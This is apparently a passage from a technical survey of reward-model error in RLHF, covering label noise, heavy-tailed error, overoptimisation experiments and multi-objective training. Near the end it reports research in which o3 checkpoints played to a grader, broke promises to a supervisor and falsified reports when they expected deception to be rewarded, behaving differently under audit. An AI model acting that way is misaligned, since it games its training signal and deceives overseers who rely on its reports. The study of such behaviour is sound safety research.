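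Classical error can't cause such a fall. If r and e are independent under the reference policy, multiplying the probabilities by exp(t · r) · exp(t · e) leaves r and e independent, so the true reward keeps rising at the rate Var_t(r). But the noisy score needs 1/λ times as much KL divergence for the same gain. With the normal distributions from the best-of-16 example, the true reward rises by t with or without the noise, while the divergence is t²/2 without noise and t² with it. A true gain of 1.25 therefore requires a divergence of 0.78 with a perfect score and 1.56 with the noisy one.

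A large error in the learned reward can move the policy a long way without making its responses any worse on average. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) expresses the divergence between the policy trained on the learned reward and the one trained on the true reward in terms of the variance of the error. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the difference in true reward between those two policies depends on the covariance between true reward and error.

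Rescaling matters slightly more here than in best-of-n because the objective subtracts the penalty from the score. Halving the score has the same effect as doubling β. In the normal example with the unscaled noisy score, the true gain is 1/β and the penalty, β · t², is also 1/β, so training produces no net gain by the developer's own objective. Multiplying the score by λ gives a net gain of 1/(4β), the most any rescaling can achieve. A developer who chooses β by trying different values and looking at the responses may make the same correction without knowing it.

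### Error that follows a feature

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* defines differential error as error that varies with another variable. For a reward model, the variables to worry about are those the policy can change, such as length or tone.

Suppose the error in the normal example equals the response's length, measured in standard deviations from the average, and that length is unrelated to quality among the reference policy's responses. All the reward and divergence figures stay the same. But the covariance rule also applies to length, and Cov(length, r̂) = 1, so mean length rises by one standard deviation per unit of t. At β = 0.5, mean length is two standard deviations above the reference policy's mean, which is longer than about 98% of the reference policy's responses.

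Judges who didn't care about length within the usual range may well dislike answers that long. The error would then no longer be independent of the true reward, and the second part of the covariance would turn negative. An error tied to a feature such as length is also easier for a network to learn than one peculiar to a single response, because a policy that has learned to write more on one prompt can do so on every other prompt.

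Shapira and colleagues apply the rule to sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false belief. To first order, training increases agreement if the agreeing responses have a higher average reward than the correcting ones. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the reference policy's rate of agreement, so a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs changes little. When training is strong, the average can give the wrong prediction, because a few agreeing responses with very high scores can outweigh many mediocre ones. In their experiments, such reward gaps were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration.

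### Heavy-tailed error

Extreme errors are very rare when errors are normally distributed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso asked what a KL penalty achieves when extreme errors are more common. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

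Their main theorem says that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policy has an average reward as high as you like and a divergence from the reference as close to zero as you like. To prove it, they choose a high threshold T and raise the probability of exceeding it to 1/T. Each response above the threshold has a reward greater than T, so together these responses add at least about 1 to the mean. If the reference policy exceeds T with probability 1/T³, the divergence is only about 0.013 for T = 1,000, and it shrinks further as T grows. With a normal reward of variance 1, the same gain requires a divergence of 0.5. If the heavy tail comes from error, the learned reward can grow without limit while the true reward ends up no better than at the start. They also prove that with light tails and independent error, the true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided it has no upper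 limit.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. Scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, but random strings of tokens gave an ambiguous result for one of the models. A search for high-scoring token sequences also found none that a policy could exploit without a large divergence. Using the best sequence 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and a gain of less than 0.03.

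They still had to explain why true reward had fallen in other people's experiments. Their explanation was that error and true reward are not independent in practice, and they gave an example where the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true reward, but the gain still vanishes.

Unequal variance is enough to cause this. Suppose a model writes eight good answers, worth 1, and eight bad ones, worth 0. Scores for the good answers are centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and scores for the bad ones are centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The highest-scoring good answer averages 1.71 and the highest-scoring bad one averages 2.85. A bad answer usually gets the top score, even though the score is unbiased for both groups.

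Later work has mostly addressed the theorem's assumptions. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence and distinguishes several strengths of the effect. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, another measure of distance between distributions. It proves that capping this divergence limits how far the reward can inflate, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

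Gui and colleagues studied best-of-n with a bounded true reward and independent errors. As n grows, the true reward of the chosen answer approaches its maximum if the errors are normal, and plateaus if they follow a Laplace distribution, whose tails shrink exponentially. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually falls back to the average of a random choice. It can fall below that average if the errors are normal but vary most for bad answers. In real pools of 32 responses per prompt, such failures were rare and confined to code generation. They warn that a pool can't be used to test a larger n, so the result is reassuring about best-of-n at ordinary sizes but provides little evidence about long training runs.

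### Noise in the human labels

Some of the error in the score begins with the people who choose between responses. The Bradley–Terry model allows for inconsistent judges and depends on their inconsistency, because how often they disagree determines the gap between two rewards. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) simulated this randomness, which changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. Performance still followed the same trend as with noiseless labels, though the fit was slightly looser.

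Mistakes on top of that randomness cause bias. Suppose judges would prefer one response with probability 0.90, but 10% of all labels get flipped at random, perhaps by careless clicking. The data then show a preference of

0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.82.

The reward gap is the log-odds of the preference, and it shrinks from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.82/0.18) = 1.52. More labels make the estimate of 1.52 more precise but do not move it closer to 2.20.

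Random flips at any rate below 50% leave the better response ahead. For two responses that start equally likely, the policy at β = 1 would favour the better one by 4.6 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. The main effect is therefore weaker optimisation, as if β were larger, but the log-odds shrink unevenly. A true preference of 0.60 keeps 80% of its log-odds, while one of 0.99 keeps only 46%, and no log-odds gap can exceed 2.20 however clear the preference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a different kind of noise, in which judges become less sensitive to every difference. Doubling its temperature setting halves every gap, so a 90% preference becomes 75%, and doubling β would have the same effect on the policy.

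Because the shrinkage is uneven, the flipped data also no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. If judges prefer A to B and B to C with probability 0.90 each, the model implies a gap of 4.39 between A and C. After the flips, the gaps are 1.52 between A and B, 1.52 between B and C, and 2.09 between A and C, but the model requires the first two to sum to the third. The fitted rewards are then a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer collected.

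Label flips are worse when their probability depends on the response. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models flips whose probability varies from one example to the next. Suppose judges would prefer a short correct answer to a long wrong one 60% of the time if they checked both, but 30% of the time they skip the check and choose the longer one. The short answer then wins only 0.7 × 0.60 = 42% of comparisons, so the noise becomes differential error and the reward model learns to rank the wrong answer first.

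Even random flips can lead to this indirectly. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) flipped labels at random in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Flipping 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses was more sensitive, and halved when 16% of labels were flipped for one model and 33% for another. The correlation between score and length grew from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half were flipped, which left the labels with no information. A plausible explanation is that the network already leans towards length, and that this matters more as the signal from the labels weakens.

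The flip rate in real data is uncertain. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) uses software that flags suspicious labels, and its estimates range from 1.4% for one public dataset to 48% for another. The highest figures probably include many honest disagreements, since a true flip rate of 48% would leave almost nothing to learn. But judges also contradict themselves. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that the median judge in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated.

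With a known flip rate ε, a developer can undo the bias. The true preference in the example is (0.82 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.90. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds the same correction into the training loss, which becomes

[(1 − ε) · L(preferred, rejected) − ε · L(rejected, preferred)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. This corrects flips at a single uniform rate and can't repair a preference for length.

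### The standard corrections and their data

The simplest correction for attenuation is to divide the slope by the reliability, λ. Tribbia (2026) did this in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, using synthetic data where the true effect of model quality on user activity was 1.0. The uncorrected estimate was 0.876 and the estimated reliability was 0.861, so the corrected estimate was 0.876/0.861 = 1.017. The correction is exact only for linear models, so it was an approximation for Tribbia's nonlinear model.

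Regression calibration replaces the noisy measurement with the expected true value given that measurement and any other known variables. With one noisy variable and a straight-line model, this is the same as dividing the slope by λ.

In simulation-extrapolation, the analyst adds extra noise to the measurement, sees how the slope changes, fits a curve and extends it back to zero error. In the return-rate example the slope starts at 2. Adding noise with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the original error variance lowers it to 1.6, 1.33, 1.14 and 1. A quadratic curve through these points reaches about 3.0 at zero error, well short of the true 4. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) found the same tendency to undercorrect across many simulated medical studies, with a median bias of −19.0% for simulation-extrapolation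 and 0.8% for regression calibration.

| Correction | Extra data |
|---|---|
| Dividing by λ | The reliability ratio, usually from repeated measurements |
| Regression calibration for random error | The error variance, from repeats or earlier studies |
| Regression calibration for systematic error | A better measurement on part of the sample |
| Simulation-extrapolation | The error variance |
| Robust DPO | The flip rate |

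Repeated measurements are hard to get from a reward model because it gives the same response the same score every time. Developers could compare separately trained models, but models trained on the same preference data share some errors, which would make the estimate of λ too high. For systematic error, *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers studies of diet, calls for measuring a subsample with a reference instrument. For a learned reward, the natural reference is careful human judgement of some of the responses.

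Which responses people judge also matters. Guo, Xu and Murphy (2023), in *Online learning in bandits with predicted context*, studied systems that choose actions from a noisy reading of the situation, such as a prediction that someone is stressed. The standard correction for errors in that reading fails on the resulting data, however much there is, because the errors influenced which actions were chosen. Reweighting the observations by the probability of each choice fixes the correction. The best-of-16 winners have the same problem. Their errors average +1.25, so a correction that assumes an average of zero would be wrong for them.

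### When a correction changes the choice

Unlike a simple rescaling, a correction that treats two responses differently can change which one wins.

Regression calibration does this if it includes the feature that causes a differential error. In the example where the error is exactly length, regressing human judgements on both score and length would recover the true reward completely and raise the best-of-16 gain from 1.25 to 1.77.

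*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) derives a rule that shrinks each noisy reward estimate towards the average for its own prompt, by an amount that depends on the noise. A developer who pools responses from many prompts and keeps the top scorers would keep different responses with this rule than with the raw scores.

When some scores are more uncertain than others, it can also make sense to penalize the uncertain ones, even after calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a pessimistic score equal to the expected reward minus its variance divided by 2β. At β = 0.5, a response with expected reward 2 and variance 1.5 scores 0.5, while one with expected reward 1.5 and variance 0.25 scores 1.25. Choosing the second response means accepting a lower expected reward to avoid risk.

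Adding scores of unequal reliability is the case most relevant to auxiliary reward models. Suppose a developer values helpfulness and safety equally, and the two are independent, each with a true variance of 1. The helpfulness score has an error variance of 4, which gives a λ of 0.2, and the safety score has an error variance of 0.25, which gives a λ of 0.8.

| Response | Helpfulness score | Safety score | Raw sum | Sum after multiplying each score by its λ |
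|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |

The raw sum selects P, mostly because of noise, and the calibrated sum selects Q. Over many prompts, picking the best of 16 by the raw sum gains 1.41 in total true reward, and picking by the calibrated sum gains 1.77. If the errors of the two scores are correlated, separate reliability ratios are not enough, and the developer needs to regress human judgements on both scores together. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), which analyses mixtures of surrogate rewards, gives an upper bound on the true reward lost under light training. The bound grows with the mixture's mean squared error in predicting the true reward.

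## Training against a reward model when the true reward is known

A reward model can score 95% of the reference policy's responses perfectly and still train a policy that is almost always wrong. Suppose the reference policy gives three responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05. Their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, so the only error is an overestimate of 2 on the rarest response. Training to the optimum multiplies each probability by x^score, where x = exp(1/β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. The mean true reward is then

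0.45x / (0.50 + 0.45x + 0.05x²).

The last column of the table shows how often the reward model correctly ranks two of the policy's own responses when one is truly better.

| x | β | Share of third response | Mean learned reward | Mean true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reference) | – | 5% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 91% |
| √10 | 0.87 | 21% | 1.00 | 0.59 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.43 | 50% | 1.45 | 0.45 | 9% |
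| 100 | 0.22 | 92% | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.1% |

The true reward peaks at x = √10, returns to its starting value at x = 10, and keeps falling while the learned reward rises. By the covariance rule, the peak comes when the mean score reaches 1, the score of the good response. After that, the rare error dominates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar example in which the overrated response starts with a probability of only 2%.

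Overoptimisation is the stage of training in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. To observe it in a real training run, researchers need the true reward of a great many responses, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at that scale. Most experiments therefore use a second reward model's scores as the true reward.

### The gold reward model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced this design in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They generated 100,000 pairs of responses and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter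 policy against each proxy, by best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxies to reflect that human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial policy's mean gold reward to zero. The gold reward followed these curves:

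- best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Gao and his co-authors found the formulas by trying several rather than deriving them. They chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. The divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so a curve that peaks at n = 54 would return to zero at an n of about 440,000. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at 7.4 times the divergence of its peak. But reinforcement learning can go much further from the initial policy, because each update starts from the last one. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

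Gao and colleagues link the two constants to different kinds of error. Independent noise lowers a but cannot make the true reward fall, so they attribute most of b to failures on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger proxies had a smaller b. More comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. Training on the same data four times did not match the benefit of collecting four times as much.

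Two of the results are surprising. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the learned reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward, and otherwise had the same effect as stopping early. This second finding may depend on the training settings.

### What later experiments changed

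Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which do not use a separate reward model (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*).

With an imperfect reward model, the true reward can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026). In the three-response example, the true reward would fall from the start if the reference policy's mean score were already above 1.

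Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. It proves that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward among responses, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that would suit a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise the limit. With p = 1, the logarithm is 7.1 for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000. Collecting 500 times as much data therefore justifies less than twice the divergence and raises the limit on the gain by 37%.

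The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, M, grew from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold reward rose roughly in line with √(log M), which explained 97–99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the exact form remains uncertain.

The theory explains the height of the peak better than the fall after it. It assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison gives information only about the responses compared. Real reward models generalise from one response to another, which is how they come to overrate a whole class of responses. The proxy in the proof is also the best possible prediction of the true reward from the data, so its errors are Berkson errors. Optimising it too hard therefore wastes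 effort but does not lower the true reward on average.

### Low test error and high regret

Overoptimisation raises the question of how accurate a reward model has to be before training on it is safe. Regret is the usual measure of the damage: the gap in true reward between the best available policy and the one that training produces. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove that a low enough expected test error guarantees low regret. They also prove that for any fixed level of test error, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model achieves that error and still leads to high regret, which they call an error-regret mismatch.

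The results are compatible because "low enough" depends on the test data. Suppose every response has a probability of at least m in the test data, and the mean absolute error is ε. Then no response can have an error larger than ε/m, because that error alone would push the mean above ε. The reward model can therefore overrate the highest-scoring response and underrate the best one by at most ε/m each, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring response has a regret of at most 2ε/m. If the rarest response appears once in 20 tests, a mean error of 0.0025 guarantees a regret of at most 0.1. If it appears once in a billion, the same guarantee requires a mean error of 0.00000000005, and language models have far more than a billion possible responses.

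The second result comes from keeping the reward model's error on the bad response fixed while making that response rarer. In the three-response example, the mean absolute error is 0.05 × 2 = 0.10. Moving most of the third response's probability to the first, so that the third falls from 5% to 0.05%, reduces the mean error to 0.001. The reward model would now look almost perfect in a test. But the third response still has the highest score, so a policy that maximised the score would always give it and earn a true reward of 0 when 1 was available.

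The KL penalty delays this outcome. The third response overtakes the second at β = 0.46 when the third is at 5%, and at β = 0.15 when it is at 0.05%. A hundredfold reduction in test error therefore makes it safe to weaken the penalty only about threefold.

A fixed penalty does give some guarantee. If the scores span a range of R, the optimal policy cannot make any response more than exp(R/β) times as likely as the reference policy does, so

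mean absolute error under the trained policy ≤ exp(R/β) · mean absolute error under the reference policy.

In the example, R = 2, so the multiplier is 10 at β = 0.87, 100 at β = 0.43 and nearly 500 million at β = 0.1. The inequality also assumes that the test responses come from the reference policy, but many reward model tests use responses from other models. A penalty strong enough to make the multiplier small keeps the policy close to the reference, which limits both the damage and the improvement. Fluri and colleagues show that problems similar to those in the unregularised case persist with the kinds of regularisation that RLHF uses.

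No training method can avoid regret in every case. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure coverage by C, the average of π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over the responses of a good policy π*. If the good policy always gives a response that the reference gives 1% of the time, C is 100. They prove that for any method of choosing responses, there are cases with regret of at least ¼ · √C · ε, where ε is now the root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses. With C = 100 and ε = 0.1, this minimum is 0.25. A developer can lower it by making the reward model more accurate or by starting from a policy that already gives good responses fairly often.

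### Reweighting the old comparisons

One way to keep the reward model accurate as the policy moves is to retrain it on the comparisons most relevant to the current policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, do this without collecting new labels. They multiply the training loss on each pair of responses by

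[π(y1|x) · π(y2|x)] / [π_ref(y1|x) · π_ref(y2|x)],

where π is the current policy. The weighted loss on the old data then has the same expected value as the ordinary loss on fresh pairs from the current policy.

The correction matters because a reward model cannot match the judges everywhere. With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent the true reward, minimizing the ordinary loss would recover it without the weights. A less flexible model will make errors on some responses, and the weights shift those errors toward responses that the current policy no longer gives.

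Retraining the reward model after every policy update would take too many resources, so they retrained it after every 100,000 training samples. They also moved the reference point for the KL penalty to the current policy, reasoning that the reward model was now most accurate there. An 8-billion-parameter gold model compared the trained policies' summaries of online posts with reference summaries. For a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate averaged over three runs rose from 62.9% with ordinary training to 73.6% after two rounds of retraining. The gain was 28 percentage points for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and 15 for a 6.9-billion-parameter one, each from a single run. On a chatbot task, the gains were only about 3 to 4 points.

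It is doubtful how much of this comes from the importance weights. In a single-run comparison on the summarisation task, ordinary training won 59.6% of the time. Moving the KL reference without retraining the reward model raised this to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with one round of retraining and 71.7% with two. Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights, which vary widely, by raising them to the power 0.001. That turns a millionfold ratio into a difference of about 1.4%, which is too small to correct much for a change of policy. The method works in these experiments, but they support its statistical explanation less strongly.

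Reweighting also cannot account for responses that the policy has learned to give but that never appear in the old data. Better tuning doesn't fix this, because there are no examples of those responses to reweight.

### Stopping to collect fresh judgements

New judgements can cover such responses. Under the assumptions that a and b stay constant and that distances add up across rounds, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts the value of refitting the reward model. Covering a total distance d in k equal rounds gives a gold reward of

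d · (a − b · log d + b · log k),

which is b · d · log k more than a single round. Refitting therefore counteracts the errors behind b but not the ordinary noise behind a, and each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. The real returns may shrink faster. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation but brought smaller gains with each round.

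Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested how few fresh judgements would be enough. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments in AI alignment. Stronger Claude models replaced human experts, writing detailed feedback and giving a score. The proxy was built on the same model as the policy.

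In the version that updates the proxy's prompt, the procedure is:

1. Train the policy on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
2. Ask the expert to judge 100 new responses.
3. If the expert's scores have not fallen significantly, carry on training.
4. If they have, collect expert feedback on the current policy's responses, use it to write a new grading prompt, and resume.

Ye and Benton checked frequently because overoptimisation proved hard to reverse. In a second version, they fine-tuned the proxy on the expert's written judgements. These proxies were more robust, so Ye and Benton refitted them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for a turning point.

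Training each policy directly on the expert's scores took on the order of 100,000 judgements. As a measure of success, the table gives the share of the resulting improvement that each other method recovered, and how many times fewer judgements it used.

| Treatment of the proxy | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated, stopped at its peak | 8% | 39% |
| New rubric in its prompt | Up to 35%, about 50 times fewer | About 35%, about 30 times fewer |
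| Fine-tuned on written judgements | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer; or 100%, 3 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

Rewriting the prompt took few resources but did no better for Haiku than leaving the proxy unchanged and stopping training in time. Fine-tuning did much better, but it needed the written feedback. A proxy trained on the same number of expert scores without the text led to overoptimisation within 200 steps in every round.

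Ye and Benton also tracked the correlation between proxy and expert scores among responses to the same prompt. Each refit raised the correlation, and further training lowered it again. Measuring it reliably took about 1,000 judgements, and even then the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was positive. The covariance rule describes exact reweighting of probabilities, which neural network training only approximates, so a positive correlation is stronger evidence that a proxy isn't bad than that it is good.

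The experiments were small, with one or two runs per method, and the AI expert's repeated scores for the same work varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100. The savings in AI expert labels count as savings in human labels only if the AI expert agrees with human experts.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) updates the reward model more continuously by giving it access to the policy's internal activations during training. This is meant to stop the policy from exploiting a fixed pattern in the reward model's scoring. In one case, a reward model had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies.

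### Discounting rare responses

Without new labels, a developer can still be pessimistic about high scores on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. The KL penalty discourages such responses only weakly. Suppose a policy moves half of its probability to a response that the reference gives once in a million times. The KL divergence is about 6, while the χ² divergence, defined here as half the average squared change in relative probability, is about 125,000.

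Huang and colleagues use the χ² divergence to choose among sampled responses. With this penalty the optimal policy is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{0, (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β},

where λ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the KL solution grows exponentially. Low-scoring responses drop out altogether.

In the three-response example, the χ² policy at β = 0.55 gives the second response 82% of the time, the third 18%, and never the first. Its mean true reward is 0.82, compared with at most 0.59 under any KL penalty. But β can't be too small, because at 0.05 or below the χ² policy gives only the third response.

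Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen β, the pessimistic method achieves the lowest regret possible in their setting, up to a constant factor. Best-of-n cannot always do so, because increasing n makes both good responses and badly overrated ones more likely to appear in the sample. In their bound on regret, the benefit of finding good responses appears as a term that shrinks roughly as C/n, and the harm from overrated ones as a term that grows as √n · ε. In the pessimistic method, β controls the caution, and the sample size can grow without invalidating the guarantee.

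They tested the pessimistic method on mathematics and science questions with known answers, using the small model Phi-3-Mini, four reward models and 8,192 sampled responses per question. On school mathematics with the smallest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to a single answer, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%, so pessimism brought no benefit. Many of the other differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also somewhat favoured the pessimistic method, because it used the best β for each task while n stayed at 8,192.

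Another way to detect doubtful scores is to train an ensemble of reward models and lower a response's score when they disagree. In experiments using Gao's setting, ensembles reduced overoptimisation both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in the same year that ensembles mitigate the problem but do not eliminate it. Models trained on the same comparisons can share errors, which this method cannot detect because the models agree.

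### When the policy can represent its grader

In all these experiments, the policy finds the reward model's errors by trying responses and receiving scores. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for a policy that could deliberately manipulate its reward model, which their models could not do. Later models can reason about how they will be graded. One training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, asked for a random odd number, answered 4 after noticing stray data that described a grader rewarding even numbers.

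*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether this tendency grows during training. The study defines reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot easily detect it, because a model whose goal is to help the user and one whose goal is a high score behave alike whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not solve this, since a capable model may recognise the test.

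They changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers. For one copy of a model, the documents described a grader that preferred one coding style and users who preferred the opposite. For a second copy, they swapped the preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use the style:

rate(grader prefers it, users prefer the opposite) − rate(grader prefers the opposite, users prefer it).

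A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. Other versions replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please one known party and tested whether it could identify that party. It did in most cases, though the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations.

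They then applied the method to four checkpoints from an o3 reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints favored the grader over each of the other parties more than the earlier ones did. Results changed little for conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

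Another test measured the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| What the documents describe | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

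The gap between the two rows grew from 16 points to 78. The absolute rates are less informative, because documents about honesty seem to have made the early checkpoint more honest regardless of their claims about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

The second row is as troubling as the first for anyone relying on a surrogate. When the models believed that the grader rewarded honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one. An audit that looked like a test of honesty would therefore have ranked the late checkpoint as more honest, although it was much more willing to deceive when it expected deception to be rewarded.

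Surrogacy is a comparison between two policies. But if a policy's behaviour depends on how it represents the grader, one set of weights can act as two policies, and an audit measures only the one that appears under audit conditions. Unlike such a policy, the drug encainide could not adapt to the monitor that counted patients' heartbeats. A policy that represents its grader may also infer the grader's errors on a prompt it has never seen, so the rarity of those errors in the reference policy's responses offers less protection.

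Fresh labels help with errors that judges can see in the responses they receive, but they don't show how the policy would respond if it expected a different grader or none. Højmark and colleagues add that more varied training may not remove the tendency to respond according to the expected grader, because a policy that correctly predicts the grader earns the same reward as one that shares the developer's aims.

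The evidence comes from one model family before safety training, and the grader in the documents was an automatic code grader, so applying the result to learned preference rewards is an inference. But the evidence still implies that any test of whether a learned reward can stand in for human judgement has to vary what the policy believes about its grader, as well as the prompts and responses.

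## Multi-objective preference training with an auxiliary reward model

Developers often want a model to be both helpful and safe, but collect new human comparisons for only one of these qualities and rely on an existing (auxiliary) reward model for the other. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO), which trains on both at once without reinforcement learning. Its loss is simple enough to show exactly how the auxiliary model's errors reach the policy.

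### From the loss to the policy

Suppose people have compared pairs of responses for helpfulness, and an already trained reward model scores safety. Write r1 for the true helpfulness reward, r̂2 for the learned safety score, and w1 and w2 for their weights, which add up to 1. Let h be log(π/π_ref), and let Δ mean the value for the preferred response minus the value for the rejected one. MODPO minimises the average of

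−log σ((β/w1) · Δh − (w2/w1) · Δr̂2).

This is the ordinary DPO loss when w2 = 0. The extra term, called the margin, stays fixed during training. Subtracting it encourages safe responses, despite the minus sign. If the safety model favours the preferred response, the policy needs a larger Δh to reach the same loss, so it moves further towards that response.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of judges preferring one response to another equal the difference in r1. With unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough policy, the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals those log-odds for every pair:

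(β/w1) · Δh − (w2/w1) · Δr̂2 = Δr1.

Multiplying by w1 and rearranging gives β · Δh = w1 · Δr1 + w2 · Δr̂2. This holds for every pair of responses to a prompt, so

β · log(π/π_ref) = w1 · r1 + w2 · r̂2 + constant,

where the constant depends only on the prompt. Reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of the two rewards has the same optimum.

Now replace r̂2 with r2 + e2, the true safety reward plus the error. The error multiplies the odds of response A against response B by

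exp((w2/β) · (e2(A) − e2(B))).

With w2 = 0.5 and β = 0.1, overrating A by 0.2 relative to B multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(5 × 0.2), or about 2.7. At β = 0.5, the other value Zhou and colleagues tested, the factor is about 1.2.

### Why more comparisons don't help

Suppose A and B are equally safe, and judges find A more helpful in 52.5% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.1. With a correct safety model and the same settings, training would multiply the odds of A against B by 1.65. If the safety model overrates B by 0.2, training multiplies them by 0.61, and the policy moves towards B, the worse response.

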